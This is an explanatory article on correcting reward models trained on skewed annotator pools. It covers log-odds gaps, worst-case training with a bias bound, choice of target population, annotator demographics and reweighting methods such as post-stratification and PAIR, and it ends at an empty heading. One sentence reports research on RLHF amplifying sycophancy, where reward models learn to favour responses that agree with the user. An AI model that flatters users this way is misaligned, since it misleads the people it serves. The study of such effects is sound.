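# Correcting a reward model trained on unrepresentative annotators: worst-case training with a known size and direction of bias

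## How a skewed annotator pool enters a reward model

A reward model scores a language model's responses so that the difference between two scores predicts which response people prefer. Developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of fitting a language model to human judgment after it has learned to write from large amounts of text. Annotators compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The developer fits a reward model to these comparisons and then trains the language model toward responses with high scores.

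A reward model is trained on comparisons made by an annotator pool but ought to reflect the preferences of a target population, and the two groups rarely match. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes annotators as paid workers, often crowdworkers or contractors. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reward model has to generalize from its annotators to a much broader population of users. If a taste is more common in the pool than in the population, the reward model's scores will favor it.

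Statisticians have proposed a remedy for unrepresentative samples in health surveys. They assume a maximum size for the bias that remains after the usual corrections, and they fit a model to the worst-case population within that limit. An analyst may also assume the direction of the bias. Whether this method suits preference data depends first on how the bias enters the reward model's scores.

### From comparisons to scores

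Most reward models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Because the probability depends only on the gap, adding ten points to every score changes no prediction. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the absolute level of a reward, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

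Training adjusts the scores to minimize the log loss. For each comparison, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the response the annotator chose. The loss is 0.11 if that probability was 90% and 2.30 if it was 10%, so confident mistakes produce large losses.

Now fix one pair of responses. Let p be the pool share, the fraction of the pool that prefers A, and let g be the gap r(A) − r(B). The average log loss on the pair is

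−p log σ(g) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(g))

and its slope in g is σ(g) − p. The loss falls as long as the predicted share σ(g) is below p and rises once it is above. The minimum therefore lies where σ(g) = p, which means

g = log(p / (1 − p))

This quantity is the log-odds of the pool share. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves more generally that minimizing the log loss over many pairs amounts to bringing the predicted shares as close as possible to the shares in the data. With enough data, training finds scores that reproduce every share if such scores exist. Otherwise it finds the nearest fit, as when majorities of annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In practice, the same neural network scores responses to every prompt, and most pairs get only a label or two, so the score gap for any single pair only tends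 toward the log-odds.

### A pool of two groups

Take one prompt and two responses, A and B, and suppose that two groups of people disagree about them.

| | Share of the pool | Share of the population | Members who prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 75% | 50% | 80% |
| Group 2 | 25% | 50% | 40% |

The pool share is p = 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.70. The population share q, the fraction of the target population that prefers A, is 0.50 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.60. A reward model trained on this pool learns a gap of log(0.70/0.30) = 0.85. The gap that matches the population is log(0.60/0.40) = 0.41, less than half as large.

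The reward model still ranks the two responses correctly, but the error in the gap does some harm. On comparisons by the population, the gap of 0.85 has an average log loss of 0.696, against 0.673 for the gap of 0.41. A reward model that gave A and B the same score would have a loss of 0.693, slightly better than the one that learned from the pool. The size of the gap also matters when the language model trains against the scores. Halpern and colleagues note that under strong optimization even a small gap can shift a large amount of probability from one response to another. And the ranking is correct only because Group 2's preferences are not too far from Group 1's. If just 10% of Group 2 had preferred A, the share preferring A would have been 0.625 in the pool and 0.45 in the population, and the reward model would have ranked the two responses in the wrong order.

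The gap of 0.41 is right in that it reproduces the population share, but it need not equal the average of people's individual rewards. Suppose that each member of Group 1 picks A 80% of the time and each member of Group 2 picks it 40% of the time. Their individual gaps are then 1.39 and −0.41, and the population average is 0.49. Comparisons alone cannot determine that average. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that with only two annotators and two responses, no algorithm recovers the mean reward for every possible population, even from unlimited and perfectly representative data. For example, an annotator who almost always picks A and another who picks it about 20% of the time together also produce a share of 0.60, but their average gap grows without limit as the first annotator approaches certainty.

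Even a perfect sample would not reveal a neutral "human preference." *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point that a score from pooled comparisons summarizes an aggregation rule, which depends on who was in the sample as well as on the model and the loss. Correcting a skewed pool means getting the population share right, which is a more modest aim than measuring how much people value each response.

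### Why more labels do not help

Collecting more labels from the same pool makes the estimate more precise but does not remove its bias. With 100 labels on the pair, a 95% confidence interval for the share that prefers A runs from about 0.61 to 0.79. With 10,000 labels, it runs from 0.69 to 0.71. The interval narrows around the pool's share of 0.70, so the population share of 0.60, which the smaller dataset barely excluded, now looks impossible. An unlimited supply of labels from this pool would give about the same mean squared error as 24 labels from randomly chosen members of the population.

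Some large surveys have produced even lower figures. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys of American adults with official counts of first COVID-19 vaccinations. By May 2021, a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points, and the US Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey, with about 75,000 responses per wave, overestimated it by 14. A panel of only about 1,000 people stayed close to the official figure. The polling firm Ipsos had recruited them by mail and given some of them internet access. Bradley and colleagues estimated that the weekly Facebook sample was only as accurate as a random sample of fewer than 10 people for estimating the national vaccination rate in April 2021.

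Annotators get tired, misread a response or click the wrong button. If these errors are independent and favor neither side, collecting more labels averages them out. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk distinguish this noise from a persistent shift, which remains after averaging even when every annotator works independently. They suggest that stressful working conditions may change what annotators reward. That is still a hypothesis, but averaging doesn't remove any lasting difference between the pool and the population, whatever its cause. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) describe a related case in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. When annotators favor responses that agree with the user, the learned reward favors them too, and further training can amplify this bias.

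### Recorded and unrecorded characteristics

A developer's options for correcting the gap between 0.70 and 0.60 depend on what the dataset contains. If group membership is a recorded characteristic, the dataset lists each annotator's group. A developer who also knows that the population divides evenly between the groups can then bring the share back to 0.60 by reweighting (counting Group 2's labels more heavily).

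If the dataset does not contain it, the developer sees only that 70% of the labels favor A. A representative pool from a population in which 70% of people prefer A would produce the same data. The developer cannot distinguish these two situations by analyzing the labels, however many there are, and needs outside information, either a better sample or an assumption.

*Learning from a Biased Sample* (Sahoo, Lei and Wager, 2022) builds its method on this distinction and illustrates it with the vaccine surveys. People without a college education were under-represented by at least twenty percentage points, but the surveys had asked about education, so an analyst could adjust for it. People who distrust health authorities were probably under-represented too, but nobody had recorded that. Adjusting for recorded traits can fall well short. The Household Pulse survey weighted its respondents by education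 and by race and ethnicity, yet according to Bradley and colleagues its vaccination estimate was still more than ten points too high in late May 2021. Bradley and colleagues suggest political partisanship as one possible reason, but the survey data could not be used to check this because US census agencies may not ask about political preference.

Preference datasets often record less than a health survey does. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report that these datasets typically contain the prompts, responses and labels, and often timestamps. They only sometimes include identifiers for individual annotators, and they usually omit workload, breaks and what an annotator read earlier in the day.

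A missing characteristic biases the reward model only if, among people who match on the recorded characteristics, it affects both who ends up in the pool and what they prefer. If 80% of Group 2 had also preferred A, the pool's lopsided make-up would not have biased the result for this pair. The same pool can therefore be badly skewed for a question about religion but adequate for one about arithmetic.

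### Training for the worst case

When a developer cannot determine the population share from the data, they can still consider which values are plausible and train for the least favorable one. Distributionally robust optimization is a systematic way to do this. The developer first defines a set of populations that could have produced the annotator pool. Training then selects the reward model whose average loss on its worst population in the set is lowest.

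Sahoo and colleagues stress that the set of possible populations must be large enough to contain the true one but not so large that the model becomes needlessly cautious. Learning is impossible if nothing links the population to the training data. The set they use allows any amount of selection on recorded characteristics but limits the effect of unrecorded ones to a factor Γ (gamma), the bias bound.

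The calculation relies on a quantity from finance, the conditional value-at-risk or CVaR, which is the average loss over the worst given fraction of cases. Suppose a reward model has the following losses on ten comparisons:

0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9, 1.3, 1.9

The CVaR is 1.6 for the worst 20% of cases, which is the average of the two largest losses. It is 1.04 for the worst half and 0.64 for all ten cases, where it equals the ordinary average.

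CVaR is also the highest average loss that reweighting the cases can produce if there is a cap on how much any one case may count (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026, *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*). With a fraction of 20%, the cap is five times the normal weight. The reweighting that raises the average loss most puts all the weight on the two worst comparisons, which again gives 1.6. Averaging the worst fifth of the losses is therefore the same as preparing for a skewed sample, where any of these comparisons could be up to five times as common in the population as in the data.

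This would be awkward to train on directly, because the worst cases change whenever the model does. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, avoided this problem in their work on investment portfolios. For a given threshold, they average the amounts by which the losses exceed it, counting zero for losses below it, then divide by the chosen fraction and add the threshold back. The lowest value that any threshold can give is the CVaR. In the example, a threshold of 0.5 gives 1.85, a threshold of 1.5 gives 1.70, and every threshold from 0.9 to 1.3 gives 1.60. A developer can therefore adjust the model and the threshold together by ordinary minimization, without identifying the worst cases in advance. The RU loss of Sahoo and colleagues, named after Rockafellar and Uryasev, applies the same method to biased samples.

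This protection reduces accuracy when the data were right. In an example from Löhr and colleagues, an outcome has a true probability of 0.8, and ordinary log loss leads to a prediction of 0.8. If only the part of each loss above a threshold of 0.5 counts, the best prediction drops to about 0.61. In the two-group example, a prediction more cautious than 0.70 would happen to be closer to the population share of 0.60. Had the population share been 0.80, the same caution would have increased the error, and a bound on the size of the bias does not distinguish the two cases. This leaves open whether such a bound, with or without a known direction, can correct the reward model or only limit the damage from the bias.

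## Choosing the target population and measuring how the annotators differ from it

The two-group example assumed a target population that was half Group 1 and half Group 2. A real developer has to choose the target, and the choice depends on why annotators' preferences should count.

### Three accounts of what annotators are for

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three accounts of the annotators' role. Under the extension account, annotators apply the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. Under the evidence account, annotators help the designers learn facts, such as whether a drug dose is correct, or a community's views, such as whether people would find a joke offensive. Under the authority account, annotators have some right to settle how the model behaves because they represent the wider public. Coyne compares these annotators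 to a small legislature.

A pool of annotators that differs from the public is not a defect if their job is to apply the designers' judgment. In OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, the researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. The population share of 0.60 in the example doesn't matter for such a project, because annotators do the job badly only when they fail to predict what the designers would choose.

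The population share is also the wrong target for questions of fact. If 60% of people think that a dangerous dose is safe, a reward model should not reproduce their opinion. A narrow pool is still a problem if it leaves out people who know something relevant. Coyne notes that sometimes only people in a particular social position can foresee how a decision would harm them. That is a reason to include a wide range of annotators, though not necessarily in proportion to their numbers in the population.

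When a developer wants to know what a community prefers, the annotator pool works like an opinion poll, and a skewed pool gives a biased estimate. The developer needs to know what share of the community holds each preference, so Coyne recommends keeping the percentage instead of reducing it to a majority verdict.

Under the authority account, a skewed pool also loses its authority, because nobody elected the annotators and their only claim to authority is that they are a random or representative sample. Reweighting could bring the estimate in the example back to 0.60, but it is less clear that reweighting could give the pool the authority of a sample that was representative from the start. How much the skew matters also depends on how the votes are combined. Under majority rule, a skewed pool changes the decision only if it puts the wrong response ahead, as it did when only 10% of Group 2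 preferred A.

Training for the worst plausible population therefore makes sense when annotators supply evidence about preferences or represent the public, but it has no clear purpose when they stand in for the designers. One dataset may need annotators in more than one of these roles. Coyne would leave questions of tone mostly to the designers, consult community standards on offensive language and seek democratic input on political controversies, with a separate annotation process for each. The developer must still decide how much each process should count, a problem that Coyne acknowledges but does not solve. Mixing the tasks is worse, because annotators told only to pick the more "helpful" or "harmless" response may answer for themselves, for the company or for the public, and their pooled labels do not estimate any one group's preferences.

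### Adults, users or conversations

A developer who wants to reflect the public still has to decide whether that means all adults or only the people who use the product. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, faced this choice in a June 2026 survey of 1,999 American users of AI assistants. Surveys usually weight their respondents to match all adults. Zou argues that this would have introduced a bias, because use of AI assistants rises with education and falls with age. The weighting would have made the sample of users more like people who do not use the products.

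Zou used two published sources to build a different target. Census data gave the number of adults in each combination of age and education. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, had published rates of assistant use by age and by education separately, and Zou used these to estimate a rate for each combination. Zou then multiplied the number of adults in each combination by its rate to estimate the number of users.

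The same calculation changes the answer in the two-group example. Suppose 60% of Group 1 and 30% of Group 2 use the assistant, and users from Group 1 have twice as many conversations with it as users from Group 2. As before, 80% of Group 1 and 40% of Group 2 prefer A.

| Target | Group 1 | Group 2 | Share that prefers A |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 50% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Users | 67% | 33% | 0.67 |
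| Users, weighted by conversations | 80% | 20% | 0.72 |

The pool share of 0.70 is well above the share for all adults, slightly above the share for users and slightly below the share for conversations. The size and direction of the bias therefore depend on which target population the developer chooses.

Users are clearly the right target population for a market survey, but the choice is less clear for a reward model. People who never use an assistant may still be affected by what it writes about them or about an election, and under the authority account they have a claim to be represented. A developer who cares mainly about whether customers like the answers has a stronger reason to choose users.

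Users also differ between products and tasks. In Zou's survey, the average age was 33 for people whose main assistant was Claude, 38 for ChatGPT and 42 for Gemini. Claude was the main assistant for 7% of users overall but for 33% of those who used AI for coding, and the proportion of users who used AI for coding fell by about four percentage points per decade of age. A reward model for a coding tool and one for a companion app could therefore have quite different target populations, even within one country.

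A more detailed target reduces precision somewhat because the weights must be more unequal. When Zou matched respondents to users by age and education, the 1,999 answers gave about as much precision as 1,800 equally weighted ones. After Zou added industry, they gave about as much as 1,300.

### Who the annotators are

The best public descriptions of annotator pools are several years old. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) compares some early pools with its own. The first column of the table counts only people whose demographic details were available, which for InstructGPT was 19 of 40 annotators.

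| Pool | People | Aged 55 or over | White | Asian | Graduate degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | 28 | 0% | 68% | 11% | 14% |
| OpenAI (InstructGPT), 2022 | 19 | 5% | 32% | 58% | 37% |
| DeepMind, 2022 | 533 | 12% | 81% | 8% | 34% |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 20% | 65% | 6% | 16% |

The three company pools had few older people, but their other biases differed in direction, so a correction that suits one pool could make another worse.

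Recruitment can make annotators differ from the target population in ways that demographic data do not show. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), Anthropic hired American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk for its 2022 study, selected the most prolific and later added workers from the freelancing site Upwork, without screening any of them for agreement. OpenAI screened its annotators for agreement with the researchers, using a 75% threshold, and so selected people partly by the preferences that the reward model would then learn. If two applicants have the same age, education and nationality, the one who shares the researchers' taste is more likely to be hired, and reweighting on demographics cannot correct for this.

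Laboratories have disclosed little about their annotators since then. In a statement about its Claude 3 models, quoted in *Decoding Alignment*, Anthropic says that outside data work platforms engage and manage the workers. The statement lists the kinds of tasks they do but gives no ages, countries or levels of education. Anthropic made a similar statement for Claude 4. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many preference judgments come from very small pools of annotators, sometimes the developer's own staff.

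Academic papers are not much better at describing their annotators. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology. Papers from 2022 to 2025 reported annotators' ages for 7.3% of tasks, gender for 8.3% and country of residence for 14.7%. They reported political orientation for 14 of about 1,900 tasks. They reported education for 47%, but the coding rules counted education as reported whenever a paper described its annotators as experts. Rates across the field may be lower still, because the search favored papers that emphasized their annotation work.

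Some newer public datasets are larger and better documented. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes Community Alignment, a set of comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. A data-labeling platform supplied the annotators, who were told to follow their own opinions instead of an external standard. The project also surveyed about 15,000 people through the polling firm YouGov, but that survey does not make the annotators representative.

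A reward model is trained on comparisons, so annotators who complete more of them have more influence on it. In Community Alignment, the median annotator completed 26 conversations, and some completed many more. If a pool has equal numbers of annotators from two groups, but each member of Group 1 does three times as many comparisons as each member of Group 2, Group 1 supplies 75% of the labels, the same skew as in the earlier example.

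### How PRISM sampled its participants

PRISM is unusual in linking each person's ratings to a detailed profile. Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Participants first answered a survey about their background, their values and what they wanted from AI. Of these, 1,396 then talked to some of 21 language models, usually in six conversations. They wrote an opening message, received up to four responses from different models and rated each on a sliding scale, recorded as a score from 1 to 100. Ratings of responses to the same message can be turned into comparisons.

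For the United Kingdom and the United States, the researchers used samples that Prolific matches to census figures for age, ethnicity and gender. Prolific required at least 300 people per sample. The researchers later found some differences from recent census data, which they could only partly correct. In other countries, they balanced men and women where they could and set quotas to give each world region a similar number of participants.

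"Census-representative" here means that a sample matches the population on three characteristics. The sample may still differ in education, income, politics, or whatever leads someone to join a site for paid studies. The dataset as a whole leans toward white, Western and educated people, so it would need correcting before it could represent the world's population. The two national samples are more representative than most annotator pools, but they are not random samples of their countries.

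### How much preferences differ between groups

Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models by how often participants preferred each one's responses, using 6,669 conversations from 1,246 people. Some rankings changed considerably by region. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven places in Africa. These shifts are hard to interpret because PRISM has only 60 participants from Asia and 118 from Africa, and even random samples of 100 people produced noisy rankings.

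In a second experiment, researchers drew groups from the census-matched samples, let each group choose the model it rated highest on average, and measured how well that model suited other people. In the American sample, models chosen by 100 men tended to suit the population less well than models chosen by 100 representative participants. Models chosen by 100 white participants appeared to suit the population better on average, but they left non-white participants worse off. An unrepresentative pool can therefore do well on average and still fail a minority, and a reward model's average loss alone would not reveal this harm.

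Women and non-binary participants also talked about gender more often than men did, and older people talked more about elections and travel. A skewed pool can therefore distort both which comparisons the dataset contains and how people answer them. Correcting the share for each pair does not correct the mix of topics.

PRISM may exaggerate how much groups disagree in ordinary use, because its designers asked participants to devote two of their six conversations to their values and two to controversial subjects. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) studied more everyday judgments. Ten people read each scenario and chose the better of two actions, which produced about 23,000 annotations. The rate at which people chose actions that showed a given trait was similar across nationalities, ages and genders. This is good evidence against large general differences between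 those groups, but they could still disagree on particular scenarios, since differences in opposite directions would cancel out in the average.

Demographic groups also leave much of the variation between individuals unexplained. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) estimated how each PRISM participant used the rating scale, including whether they generally gave high or low scores. Of six recorded characteristics, only gender had a statistically reliable relationship with these habits after correction for multiple tests, and it accounted for 1.8% of the variation in people's baseline scores. This is limited evidence about preferences, because a generous rater scores both responses higher and the effect cancels out when they are compared. Still, adjusting for each person's habits reduced the error in predicting their ratings by 8.6% compared with using one adjustment for everyone, and demographic data could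 not have replaced the individual records this required.

### Which groups reward models resemble

A developer can also check whose opinions a finished reward model's scores resemble. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) did this for seven open reward models, using PRISM and 493 questions from American opinion surveys. Each model scored every possible answer to a question, and Yang converted the scores into percentages, as if the model were a population giving those answers. The similarity between a model and a group of people runs from 0 to 1. On a survey question with two answers, a model split 50–50 and a group split 70–30 have a similarity of 0.8.

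The choice of model made more difference than the choice of group. For PRISM participants as a whole, similarity ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 depending on the model. But on the survey questions, the order of the groups from most to least similar tended to be the same across the seven models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 means identical orders. The order was most consistent for income (0.91) and political party (0.83), and hardly consistent for citizenship (0.05). On average, the models were most similar to people from the American South and people with less formal education. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group had little effect.

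These results don't establish the composition of the annotator pools. At least one of the seven models, Starling, learned from an AI system's judgments instead of people's. The method may also favor evenly divided groups, because a reward model that gives all answers nearly the same score looks like an evenly divided population. Such a model will seem closest to the most evenly divided group, even if it has learned nothing about that group's opinions. Yang collected most of the data in 2024, and newer reward models may behave differently. This kind of audit can show that a reward model fits some people better than others, but finding out why requires records of the annotation.

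### What to record

Most of the information a correction needs is cheap to collect during annotation and difficult to reconstruct later.

| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| **For each annotator** | |
| A permanent pseudonymous ID | Shows how many labels each person supplied and allows tests on people the model has not learned from |
| Age, education, country and similar characteristics | Allows reweighting to the target population |
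| Which AI assistants they use, how often and for what | Allows a target of users or conversations instead of all adults |
| Recruitment source and results of any screening, including for rejected applicants | Shows what kinds of selection demographics may miss |
| **For each comparison** | |
| The prompt, both responses, their order on the screen and the choice, including ties | Preserves the judgment itself |
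| The topic and who chose the prompt | Separates what people ask about from what they prefer |
| The exact instructions | Shows whose judgment the annotator was supposed to give |
| The date, time and place in the work session | Helps to detect changes over time or with fatigue |

Some pairs should also go to annotators from several groups. In PRISM, participants chose their own prompts and the models generated new responses, so different people seldom judged the same pair. Without that overlap, a developer needs a statistical model to estimate how differently two groups would judge a particular pair.

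Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend reporting characteristics such as age, gender and political orientation for subjective tasks, but warn against collecting sensitive information that is unnecessary or could put annotators at risk. Participants in PRISM could decline any demographic question, and about 6% gave no usable answer on ethnicity. A developer should keep such cases as a separate category, since people who decline may differ from those who answer.

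A developer can reweight by a characteristic only if they also know how common it is in the target population, measured in the same categories. Zou had survey respondents' incomes but left income out of the main weights because no one had directly measured how assistant use varied with income.

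## Reweighting annotators on recorded characteristics

If the dataset records the trait that separates the pool from the population, a developer can correct for it directly and needs no worst-case assumption about it. Survey statisticians call the simplest correction post-stratification. They sort the sample into groups and give every member of a group the weight

w = (group's share of the population) / (group's share of the pool)

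In the two-group example, Group 1 gets a weight of 0.50/0.75 = 2/3 and Group 2 gets 0.50/0.25 = 2. Of 100 labels on the pair, 75 come from Group 1, with 60 for A, and 25 come from Group 2, with 10 for A. After weighting, the labels for A count as 60 × 2/3 + 10 × 2 = 60 and the total is still 100, so the weighted share for A is exactly 0.60.

During training, the developer multiplies the log loss on each comparison by the annotator's weight. The loss is then lowest when the model's predicted probability equals the weighted share, so the learned reward gap falls from 0.85 to 0.41. The developer should compute the weights from each group's share of the labels rather than its share of the annotators. The weights also assume that the labels on each pair divide between the groups roughly as they do in the whole dataset. If only Group 1 judged a pair, the weighted share for that pair stays at 0.80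 whatever the weights.

Reweighting requires individual labels, which some datasets omit. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), the preference dataset HelpSteer2 originally included only the mean score from five annotators, and a later update added the individual annotations.

With several characteristics, each combination becomes a separate group, called a cell. Often the developer knows the population's age distribution and its education distribution but not how the two combine. *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (Arletti, Tanturri and Paccagnella, 2025) describes the usual solution, called raking. The developer adjusts the weights to match the first distribution, then the second, and repeats until both fit. Raking can still get the share of older graduates wrong when the shares of older people and of graduates are right.

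### Many small groups

Finer cells make it more plausible that the annotators in a cell resemble the other people in it, but they soon leave too few annotators in each cell. Wang, Rothschild and colleagues faced this problem in *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*, which used a poll on the Xbox gaming platform before the 2012 US presidential election. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of the electorate. Eight recorded characteristics divided the 345,858 respondents into 176,256 cells, or about two people per cell on average.

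Their solution, multilevel regression with post-stratification, first uses a regression to estimate the share in every cell from the answers of people in similar cells. The analyst then averages the estimates, weighting each cell by its size in the population. The raw Xbox answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, but the adjusted estimate on the day before the election was within 0.6 percentage points of Barack Obama's actual share.

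The regression pulls the estimates for small cells toward the overall average. Arletti and colleagues give a simplified formula:

cell estimate = (cell average + δ × overall average) / (1 + δ)

Here δ is the variance of answers within the cell, divided by the product of the number of annotators in the cell and the variance between cells. Suppose 25% of a cell prefers A, compared with 60% overall, and the variances are 0.24 within the cell and 0.02 between cells. With four annotators in the cell, δ is 3 and the estimate is 51%, while with 400 annotators, δ is 0.03 and the estimate is 26%. This keeps a few unusual annotators from changing the result much, but it also means that if a small group's preferences really are unusual, the estimate will be too close to the overall average.

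In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) applied the method to comparisons of AI systems. They recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom through Prolific. Each participant talked to two anonymous models at once and picked the better one or declared a tie. The statistical model gave each AI system an overall score plus adjustments for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics, and the researchers averaged the adjustments using census data. Age mattered most, with a system's rank in an age group differing from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnicity and 1.5 for politics. One Mistral model ranked second among British participants under 35 and tenth among those aged 55 or over.

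A developer could use the same approach for a reward model by letting its scores depend on the annotator's group and then averaging over the population. The result depends on what the developer averages. Petrova and colleagues average the scores, which in the two-group example gives a gap of 0.49 and a predicted share of 0.62. Averaging the groups' predicted shares instead gives 0.60, the true population share.

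### The PAIR experiment

*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of reweighting annotators. PAIR, short for Population-Aligned Instance Replication, copies the labels of under-represented annotators instead of weighting them. It multiplies the post-stratification weights by a constant, rounds them to whole numbers and includes each label that many times. In the two-group example, the weights of 2/3 and 2 become 1 and 3, so each label from Group 2 appears three times.

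The researchers started with 3,000 tweets that real people had labeled for offensive language and for hate speech, and drew 12 annotations for each tweet. They simulated a population with equal numbers of two types of people. If a fraction p of the real annotators had called a tweet offensive, the less sensitive type did so with probability p − β and the more sensitive type with probability p + β, with both probabilities kept between 0 and 1. The researchers built four datasets for each value of the offset β, which ran from 0.05 to 0.30 in steps of 0.05.

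| Dataset | Labels per tweet | From less sensitive people | From more sensitive people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Skewed, fewer labels | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Skewed, same number of labels | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Adjusted with PAIR | 12 | 6 | 3, each included twice |

They trained RoBERTa, a small language model often used for classification, on 2,000 of the tweets, tested it on 500, and averaged the results over five training runs. They measured calibration as the average distance between the model's predicted probability and the fraction of annotators who had applied the label. They also reported F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how well a model's yes-or-no decisions identify the labeled tweets.

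For offensive language, the skewed datasets produced worse calibration, and the error grew with the offset. The adjusted dataset did about as well as the representative one at every offset. F1 hardly differed between the four datasets, although it fell for all of them as the offset grew. A yes-or-no decision depends only on which side of a threshold the prediction falls, so a biased probability often leaves it unchanged. Developers can miss bias in a reward model for the same reason if they test only how often it picks the preferred response, since gaps of 0.85 and 0.41 both favor A and give the same accuracy.

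The results for hate speech were unclear. Only 16.7% of the annotations were positive, the scores were unstable, and replication improved neither calibration nor F1. For offsets between 0.10 and 0.20, the model trained on representative data had the worst calibration. Eckman and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of the label and the design of the simulation. If no real annotator called a tweet hateful, an offset of 0.20 gives the two annotator types probabilities of 0 and 0.20, because the first cannot go below zero. About 10% of the tweet's labels in the representative dataset are then positive. When the researchers repeated the experiment on tweets that had divided the original annotators nearly evenly, the adjusted data again performed about as well as the representative data for both hate speech and offensive language.

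The experiment shows that replication works when its assumptions hold. In the simulation, group membership was the only source of systematic disagreement and the researchers knew every annotator's group, so the experiment could not test whether real demographic data capture the differences that matter. It also used single tweets rather than pairs of responses.

### Weights in a large network

PAIR also had at least nine labels for every tweet, an advantage that preference datasets often lack. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights affect a deep network early in training, but the effect fades if the network can classify every training example correctly. A reward model can fit a pair with a single label by widening the gap between the two responses' rewards until the loss is nearly zero, whether the label has a weight of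 2/3 or 2. If annotators disagree about the pair, no gap fits every label, so the weights still affect the gap the model learns.

Collecting several labels per pair therefore helps with reweighting as well as with measuring disagreement. Stopping training early also preserves more of the weights' effect. Byrd and Lipton found that a penalty on large network parameters restored some of it, but the strength of that penalty isn't naturally tied to the population shares. A developer should check that the weights have changed the predictions.

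That check needs weighted test data. *Survey-aware Machine Learning* (2026) trained the same kind of decision-tree model on a health survey with and without weights. The two versions scored almost the same in an unweighted test, but the weighted version did better in a weighted test, though the confidence intervals overlapped. The guideline recommends weighting the evaluation first if a team can make only one change. In the two-group example, an unweighted test would favor the wrong model, because on comparisons from the pool the biased gap of 0.85 has a lower log loss (0.611) than the corrected gap of 0.41 (0.632).

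### Missing traits and unusual volunteers

Suppose the dataset in the two-group example records age but not group. In both the pool and the population, 60% of Group 1 and 40% of Group 2 are under 40. People under 40 then make up 55% of the pool and 50% of the population. Age appears to matter, since 73% of the younger annotators and 67% of the older ones prefer A. But reweighting by age moves the share who prefer A only from 0.700 to 0.697, because each age bracket still contains too many people from Group 1.

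This problem seems to be common in real annotations. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) found that language models usually predicted a person's judgments of texts better from an identifier linked to that person's earlier labels than from demographic characteristics. In a study of tweets labeled for sexism, *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) attributed 92% of the variance to the tweets and the other 8% to demographics and unexplained error combined. Some groups still differed sharply. For example, annotators from Africa were much less likely to call a tweet sexist. A characteristic that explains little of the overall variation can therefore still be worth correcting for if the pool badly under-represents a group.

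Pollsters have responded by recording more traits. Pew Research Center's *Why and how we're weighting surveys for past presidential vote* explains that Pew has weighted its main panel on party affiliation since 2014 and has also weighted it on the 2024 presidential vote since June 2025. A past vote is a recorded choice that predicts many later ones, and its total for the population is known. Developers have no obvious equivalent for annotators.

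Weighting on the right groups does not help if the members who volunteer differ from those who do not. Pew Research Center's *Assessing the accuracy of estimates among demographic subgroups* (2023) found especially large errors for adults under 30 and for Hispanic adults in online samples that anyone can join. Some respondents also misreport their characteristics, and giving them more weight can increase the error.

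Hou and Wang (2026), in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, give an example that applies equally to human volunteers. A population is split evenly between two groups. In the first group 30% agree with a statement, and in the second 70% do, so the true share is 0.50. The sample draws 70% of its members from the first group, and its members from each group are ten percentage points more likely to agree than that group as a whole. The raw estimate is 0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.52. Weighting the groups equally moves the estimate to 0.60, further from the true share, because it corrects the group proportions but not the excess agreement, and the two errors had nearly canceled.

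### The cost of large weights

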